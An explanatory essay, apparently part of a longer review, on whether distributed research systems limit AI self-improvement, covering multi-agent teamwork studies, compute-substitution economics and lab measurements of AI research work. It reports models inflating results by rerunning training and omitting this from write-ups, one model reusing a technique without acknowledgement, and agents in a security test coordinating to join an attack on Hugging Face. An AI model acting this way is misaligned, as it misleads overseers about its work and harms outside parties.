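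Two of the tasks show how equally capable models can fail in different places. In one, a supplier warned that prices would go up on Monday, when a colleague on leave had a large order planned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the order in the team's queue and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the warning four times but protected only its own orders. In the other, a patient with a latex allergy needed to be first on a colleague's surgery list. Claude checked the list, but GPT-6 Astra never opened it. Both models could do both tasks when they worked alone.

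Conflict was the one area where more capable models did worse. In these tasks, the model and a teammate had to divide resources in the way that was worth most to the two sides combined. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split every time when they worked alone, and in 84% of runs with a reasonable teammate. When the teammate pushed and threatened to leave, they reached it in only 14%. They nearly always asked what the other side needed, then usually gave in. Their deals were still worth about 95% of the best total, so the practical loss was small, but giving in could do far more harm in a group that needs someone to defend a correct answer.

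Wu and colleagues changed one member of a team and held the rest fixed, which is close to the narrow form of the question about c. But they measured how well that member worked with its teammates, and divided the facts among the team in a way that made working together a disadvantage from the start. They say it remains to be tested whether a high teamwork score predicts how much a model adds to other team tasks.

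### Two million agents

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a very large population of AI agents becomes intelligent as a group without anyone organising it. The study used Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. Moltbook had more than two million agents at the time.

They define collective intelligence as a group result better than the best that any member achieves alone:

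g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is agent i's result when working alone on problem x, and g is the group's result under interaction structure I. The group must also work without an imposed hierarchy or fixed procedure, which rules out most of the teams in this section.

The researchers placed their own agents on the network, disguised as ordinary members, to post three kinds of problem. The hardest were expert-level exam questions. Others required agents to combine facts from several contributors, and the simplest required only a basic response to earlier messages, such as continuing a count. On the exam questions, the network did far worse than individual frontier models, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant. Agents rarely combined the facts, mostly because nobody replied to the post. When agents did reply, they often combined the facts correctly. Even most of the simplest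 posts got no reply.

The millions of agents therefore barely functioned as a group. Li and colleagues observe that if agents never read one another's work, they are just separate agents, however many there are. Adding agents did little because almost no useful information passed between them. A more capable model would not have helped with a post that no agent answered, so in this case the group's structure canceled most of what better models could contribute.

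That silence is not necessarily a fixed property of AI populations, since agents on Moltbook had no shared task and no reason to answer a stranger's question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the same kind of problem in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another without an organiser, and joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues cite the incident as a warning about excessive helpfulness.

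The definition also differs from the test that matters for self-improvement. Suppose the best member of a team scores 30% and the team scores 28%, and a new model raises these scores to 90% and 88%. The team has no collective intelligence by this definition in either case, but its performance has risen by 60 percentage points.

### When structure cancels ability

A simple model in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper shows how discussion can erase an advantage in ability. Let p be the share of agents who have the right answer. In each round of discussion, an agent who is wrong becomes right with probability a, and an agent who is right becomes wrong with probability b. The change in p over one round is

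(1 − p)a − pb

so discussion helps while p is below a/(a + b) and hurts once p is above it. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the balance point is two thirds. Two teams that start at 50% and 80% then develop as follows:

| Rounds of discussion | Weaker team | Stronger team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 1 | 55% | 76% | 21 points |
| 5 | 64% | 69% | 5 points |
| 10 | 66% | 67% | 1 point |

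After one round, this looks much like the pattern in the 45% line. Discussion has helped the weaker team and hurt the stronger one, which is still well ahead. After ten rounds, the stronger team has almost no advantage left. Hutchins's highly persuasive networks had a related problem, because the messages they exchanged came to outweigh the evidence.

The cancellation depends on a and b being the same for both teams. A model that is better at finding answers may also be better at recognising them. If its agents corrected a mistake with probability 0.4 and abandoned a right answer with probability 0.02, discussion would move them towards 95% accuracy. Cancellation is most likely when a model improves at solving problems but not at judging other agents' answers, and the conflict tests suggest that this can happen.

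A team of agents can also do worse than a single agent when its members don't share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave a small open-weight model a choice among four candidates. Given all the evidence, a single copy chose correctly 92.5% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then divided part of the evidence among five copies, so that the facts known to all five favoured the wrong candidate and the facts known to only one copy favoured the right one. After debating, the copies chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, worse than random guessing. They mentioned all the facts they held separately in just 6% of cases.

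Better models seem to reduce this particular loss. In Wu and colleagues' tests of sharing and seeking information, the flagship models passed 88% of the time and the open-weight models 30%. When no agent caused trouble, working in a team lowered the flagship models' scores by about 3 points, compared with 17 for the open-weight models. The models' ability therefore affects how well a team structure works. Shalizi similarly argued that people who could do trigonometry in their heads might organise navigation differently.

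The component effect is large when all the members improve and the group can use what they produce. It was close to one for one on exam questions and clearly positive, though less certain, on longer tasks with tools. It can fall almost to zero when agents don't read one another's work, keep essential facts to themselves, or talk one another out of right answers. Improving a single member can also do little if that member has only one vote among many.

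These failures limit a particular team more than the organisation that runs it. On the crafting tasks, a company could have used one agent instead of the team, which would have raised the score from at best 34.6% to 56.8%. As long as one agent can do the whole job, bad teamwork cannot prevent the organisation from benefiting from a better model. Using one agent is no longer an option when the job is too large for it, or when the job needs something that no agent can supply by thinking, such as the results of a slow experiment.

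## When one part of a system holds back the improvement of another

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 reading, planning and programming and 20 waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did the reading, planning and programming instantly would cut the project to 20 days, making it five times as fast. An even better AI couldn't speed it up further, because only the waiting would be left.

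This is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do nothing for the steps a computer has to carry out one at a time. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. For p = 0.8, making that part 10 times as fast speeds up the job 3.6 times, and making it 100 times as fast speeds up the job 4.8 times. The limit is 5.

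Where this law applies, Chollet is right that other parts become bottlenecks when one part improves. But the law applies only if the last 20 days can't shrink. If better planning let the researchers skip half the experiments, the limit would be 10, and if an AI could predict nearly all the results, there would be hardly any limit. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much one input can substitute for another.

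### Three elasticities

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that research effort Y depends on AI labour L and one other input K, such as computing power, and that the two have equal weight. The standard formula is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes Y = √(L × K). In the table, both inputs start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. AI labour then grows while K stays at 1.

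| Elasticity σ | Y when L = 100 | Y when L = 10,000 | Y when L is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/L + 1/K). If K stays at 1, Y approaches 2 as L grows but never reaches it. This is Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work speeds up. At an elasticity of 1, each hundredfold increase in labour multiplies Y by 10, however much labour there already is.

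When σ = 1, Y behaves like the function F under the earlier square-root rule. Y is zero without computing power, but with some fixed amount of it, adding labour can raise Y without limit. An input can therefore be necessary without limiting how large Y can get.

If the elasticity is only slightly below 1, the ceiling may be too high to matter much. Forethought's research note on this formula, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that unlimited AI labour would speed up progress 32 times if the elasticity were 0.83, and about 1,000 times if it were 0.91. Economists' estimates of the elasticity in the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times.

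Forethought doubts that those estimates carry over to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers (the number of components, n), not smarter ones (component ability, c). In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they do concern component ability.

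The ceilings also assume that labour and computing power matter equally today. At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with ten times as much labour as this assumes could become only 10% faster with unlimited labour, while one with a tenth as much could become 11 times as fast.

### When the loop speeds up

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each elasticity means for the feedback loop of self-improvement. They track the quality of algorithms, A, which is roughly how much AI a laboratory gets out of a given amount of computing power, and write its growth as

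dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which labour and computing power produce together as in the formula above, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

If AI takes over all the researchers' work while the number of chips stays fixed, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so the labour inside F grows along with A. The table gives the condition for growth to keep speeding up, with an example in which φ = 0.3, λ = 0.9 and the weight on computing power is γ = 0.5.

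| Elasticity σ | Growth speeds up if | In the example | Change in growth rate when A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so it speeds up | Rises by 15% |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.75, so it slows down | Falls by 16% |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.3, so it slows down | Falls by 38% |

The three rows differ only in the ease of substitution; the problems are equally hard in each. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually reaches its ceiling, and growth can then speed up only if discoveries make further discoveries much easier. If they did, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But algorithms keep improving in every row, so a ceiling on research effort limits the speed of progress without limiting how good AI eventually becomes.

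Researchers often combine the two exponents into the returns to research effort, r = λ/(1 − φ). The condition in the first row then becomes r > 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

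Those estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) also gives a reason to discount them. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, only a third of the return is left, or about 0.4 to 0.6. The explosion then dies out even though research effort has no ceiling, so the absence of a ceiling is not enough reason to expect an explosion.

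### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used people and chips between 2014 and 2024. If chips can easily do the work of people, a company should buy many more chips per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. A doubling of relative wages would quadruple computing power per employee at an elasticity of 2, but raise it by only 41% at 0.5. With 27 yearly observations across the four companies, this method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

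Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, not computing power as such, so each experiment takes more computing power as the models grow. When they replaced computing power with the number of such experiments, the estimate dropped to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

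So the same data suggest that AI labour could replace computing power either easily or not at all. Whitfill and Wu point out a problem for the first answer. If only computing power mattered, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate.

Forethought objects to the second. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so laboratories can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Growing research staffs may have compensated for having fewer experiments, but that would mean people can replace experiments after all.

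The data are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year. Any other fixed ratio would have given the same elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong. In the second model, the assumption even implies that the number of experiments never changed.

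The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu took their figure of one-third from a news report about the same company in the same year, though different definitions may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

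Calculating the price of computing another way lowered the first model's elasticity estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the theoretical dividing line. With equal weights, that elasticity would still put the ceiling at more than 300 times the current pace. A laboratory could run into many other obstacles before reaching it.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Until someone does this, estimates rest largely on judgement. Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited computing power at 10–40%. It defines such an explosion as effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) growing 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

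### Weak links in the economy

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have made the most detailed case that bottlenecks slow down automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a large set of tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. Each task is a weak link, because producing too little of it holds back everything else. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, total output would be

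(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times as large. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to output at an elasticity of 0.3, and 2% at 0.5. Infinite productivity at cognitive work worth a third of GDP would add less than a fifth at 0.3 and half at 0.5, but would more than triple output at 0.75. These figures leave out any gain from moving people to the tasks that remain.

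Computers provide some evidence for a low elasticity. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of business income that pays for it has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%. The formula predicts this fall when an input becomes abundant while its complements stay scarce. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to do.

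Jones and Tonetti also use their model to estimate what would have happened if Americans had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950 but the machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth in business productivity since then would not have happened. Most of the gain therefore came from reorganising the work, which only the wide form of the question covers.

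For this result, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was over the years. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their forecasts depend heavily on which historical trend they extend. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Weak links delay the explosion in the second forecast but don't prevent it, because automation eventually removes them.

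Critics reply that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks and bases its speed on a period when machines were much less general. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post on the paper, lists several mechanisms the model leaves out. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks at once, whereas a company would direct its research at the tasks that hold it back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

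The fixed set of tasks is probably the less serious problem. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new procedure for an old task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. A method that makes a task unnecessary, as AlphaGo Zero did with studying records of human games, would have the same effect in their formula as infinite productivity at that task. The speed of automation matters much more, because a single system that learns many kinds of work can take over many tasks within a few years. Once the scarce tasks no longer need people, slow human improvement stops holding back the rest. Data on ordinary businesses since 1950 are a poor guide to how soon that will happen in AI research, which takes place mostly on computers.

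### A shrinking share for people

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a weak-link model to AI research. Many models add all research labour into one number, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. According to Tadepalli, this implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead assumes that AI cannot do some tasks at all, and that the share of these tasks shrinks as AI improves.

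Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do. However much computing power the AI has, research can then go at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as fast as it would with the human researchers alone. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law, and leaving 20% of the tasks to people allows a fivefold speed-up. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, because plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. The same 20% then allows a speed-up of 62 times, and 10% allows one of 366 times. The ceiling is real at any moment, but better AI raises it.

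Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires both a higher ceiling and more efficient AI. If AI learns to do more tasks while the number of chips stays the same, each task gets less computing power. AI must therefore also become more efficient, so that the same chips do more research. Each time the total amount of research doubles, both the ceiling and the amount of research a chip can do must more than double.

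To estimate how quickly the ceiling rises, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Based on how long people take to do METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. Tadepalli attributes slightly less than half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, each doubling of research raises the ceiling about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required factor of 2.

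Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within the range of published estimates and ran 200,000 simulations. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two kinds of progress in 80% of the simulations, and estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of ten.

The result for the ceiling is probably too optimistic, because the model treats the length of a task as its difficulty and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But deciding which experiment should get next month's chips might take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last things an AI learns to do well. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model gives good reason to think that a shrinking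 need for people doesn't have to stop an explosion, but it can't show whether the need for experiments would.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They divide the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

(return to research) × (response of research to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to better algorithms) > 1

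The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, is the measure of ability here. The return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third link is about 6.5, the number of points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. For the product of the three links to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

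Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9% per point. At that rate, the self-improvement loop would need to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains took the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times. All these figures are averages over a period when AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point.

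Even if the product exceeds 1, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model requires two steps, its total compute is the sum of what each step uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up until that step needs almost no compute, and then the other step limits further progress, as in Amdahl's law. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

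### Four conditions for a real limit

An input from outside an AI limits the AI's self-improvement only if all of the following are true:

1. The input is essential, so that progress cannot continue without it.
2. It is hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below 1.
3. The AI cannot supply it, either by producing more of it or by making each unit go further.
4. It grows slowly from other sources.

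Knowing that a system is distributed doesn't establish any of these four conditions. The *Palau*'s crew used a third bearing line to fix the ship's position but could have done without it, and when the gyrocompass broke, they replaced it with mental arithmetic. A good enough navigator might have drawn a better chart, and the Navy could have bought more instruments. Each of these parts belonged to the system that did the thinking, but each failed one of the conditions. Other parts might meet all four, but someone would have to examine them to find out.

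**Computing power** is essential, since an AI cannot run without chips. Whitfill and Wu's two models give opposite results on whether it is hard to replace. The AI can supply some of it indirectly, because better algorithms get more out of each chip and better products earn money for more chips, but factories and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the supply is nearly fixed over three months, which could well stop an explosion, but it would grow about 36-fold over three years. Research that only kept pace with that growth would still speed up enormously.

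Experiments are harder to get around because some need time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. If a new generation of models took six months to develop, including three months of training, infinitely fast researchers could only halve the total time. Laboratories can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much time either method can save.

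They also consider it an open question whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. If small experiments predict large ones well enough, AI can do much more with the same chips. Experiments therefore seem most likely to limit AI research, though nobody has measured how tightly.

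Human judgement is scarce and slow to grow. The number of American researchers took seven decades to increase a hundredfold, according to Chan and colleagues. The third condition is doubtful because AI companies are trying to build systems that supply this judgement themselves. If 5% of research tasks always needed people, then under Tadepalli's formula the speed-up could not exceed 20 times at an elasticity of zero, or about 2,200 times at 0.61. There is little evidence for either the 5% or the elasticity, because nobody knows which tasks will stay hard to automate. The next section covers the measurement of how much of this work AI already does.

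**Institutions** such as regulators, courts and planning authorities can impose delays that greater intelligence cannot remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Where the law requires approval, an AI cannot grant its own, so institutions easily meet the last three conditions.

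Outside institutions often do not hold back AI self-improvement, because a company can generally use a new model for its own research before anyone outside approves it. Governments could change that by requiring permission for such use. At present, institutions have more influence over the supply of chips. Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This slows the growth of computing power, but a laboratory can still improve the software it runs on the chips it already has.

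## How much of the research system AI can supply itself

The crew of the *Palau* depended on both charts and bearings. Surveyors had drawn the charts long before the voyage, and the crew could have kept using them even if every surveyor had retired. But bearings went out of date within minutes, so somebody had to keep taking new ones.

An AI depends on people in both ways. Most of what it knows comes from text people wrote before it was trained. To improve AI, it also needs a continuing supply of experiments, computing power, checks on its results and decisions about what to try next. A continuing need can slow an AI for as long as it cannot meet that need itself, which was the third of the four conditions for a real limit.

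### What an AI inherits once

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A language model condenses an enormous body of human writing into something anyone can question, much as a market price condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number. On this account, a model that explains a chemical reaction well is giving people a new kind of access to chemists' work. Hutchins similarly warned against crediting one person with what a whole community had achieved.

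The argument is convincing about where the models' abilities came from. It would support the limit view if a model could only reproduce what people had put into it, because AI research would then have to wait for people to discover things. But people have to supply their existing knowledge only once. In the formula P = F(c, n, I, E), training moves a large part of the human record from the surroundings E into component ability c, and every copy of the model then carries it, whether or not the people who wrote the record are still working.

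A model can also learn things that people have not recorded. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and developers now train language models partly on the models' own attempts at problems. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such training may help laboratories overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly.

However, people are still adding to the inherited record by publishing AI research, and each new model can learn from more recent papers than the last. If AI progress relies on these new human ideas, the record is partly a continuing input, and nobody will know how much progress depends on them until AI has to work without them.

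### Work that laboratories hand to agents

Some of the most detailed figures on what AI supplies today come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. The company estimated how often its agents finished a research task without a person stepping in, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need for them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

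| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work between August and mid-October, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 20% to 60%, the success rate would rise from 22% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, and researchers may well have delegated harder tasks as the agents got better. The figures also cover only tasks that somebody thought worth delegating.

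The gap between 79% and 25% matters more than the average. Suppose a researcher used to split the week evenly between watching training runs and writing serving code, and now does only the tasks at which agents fail. At those success rates, 48% of the old workload remains, so the researcher can finish the same work about 2.1 times as fast. But 78% of the remaining work is serving code. Making the agents perfect at monitoring would raise the speed-up only to 2.7, while getting them to succeed at half of the serving code would raise it to 2.8. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, an article on the company's previous report, makes the same point in general terms, saying that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

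OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without. The higher figure for headcount fits the idea that computing power is the scarcer input. But the choice was hypothetical, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that 101 people were surveyed.

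Anthropic tried to measure the work of its research organisation beyond delegated tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a six-step scale. The scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

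By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any category. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude's ratings of its own work are weak evidence for the exact share it led, but generous ratings could explain so large a rise only if they became much more generous over those six months.

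Neither company's figures measure how much this speeds up research. The earlier estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the view that distributed cognition limits AI self-improvement, at least in the short run, although most of the evidence remains confidential.

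A small experiment comes closer to the narrow form of the question, in which component ability rises and everything else stays the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the better model made them roughly 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, in which people can see immediately whether a change has helped.

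### Whole research projects

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. Agents do much worse at research, especially when they have to carry a project from the first idea to the final result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch AI measured their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch AI cut off their internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time, which cost thousands of dollars.

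On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. The idea seems to come from older methods in Sol's training data. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so repeating runs and keeping the best score makes even a useless method look better. The best of ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The models' records show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which uses up some of the time that the agents save.

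Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably covered SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The best result in the test therefore depended on a recent human discovery, and exposure to the idea was not enough for either model to implement it fully.

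Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on problems that had no score to optimize. They took the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer it. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

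The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day and never really changed course. The automated reviews they received covered many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and they responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

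Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have spent months on their own approach may judge the alternative harshly when they know an AI wrote it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. Getting stuck might be easier to fix, because developers can change when an agent reviews its work, how it uses its budget and when it has to start over. Some of these failures may therefore come from the interaction structure as much as from the model.

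Both tests predate the current flagship models, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Proofs and other results that are easy to check

That same autumn, AI systems settled some of the best-known open questions in theoretical computer science, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which models at both Anthropic and OpenAI refuted in October.

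The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition names a value for each of three variables and holds if at least one of them has its named value. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis the exponent for any method must grow in proportion to n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without any human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof.

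People contributed more to a second result. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and computer scientists had widely assumed that no method could do substantially better than n² steps. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that one can. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof, and in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) they bring the exponent down to 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. But the assumption ruled out any exponent below 2, so 1.9992 is enough to refute it. A 1% gain from a new training method, by contrast, could easily be hidden by chance variation between runs.

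With a reliable check, an AI can solve a problem even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one solution. Proof-checking software such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formally written proof, can pick out that solution with little computation. But suppose the only available test also passes 5% of the failures. Then about 18 attempts will pass, of which only about three will be correct, and somebody has to find out which. If each test is a training run that costs $10,000, testing all 300 attempts will cost $3 million.

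Real attempts by copies of one model are less independent than this. Still, Fortuna and Bertalanič's larger teams found extra correct answers and then lost them by voting, and a reliable check would have kept those answers.

Lean now does part of the proof checking that used to require referees, seminars and colleagues. Mathematicians have also already chosen many of the questions. For example, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis around 2000, and researchers spent the next two decades working out what depended on it. An AI that takes up such a problem starts with a good question and a clear test of success, so it needs little else from outside except computing power. A laboratory trying to improve its next model has to work out for itself which questions are worth asking, and its tests are slower and less certain.

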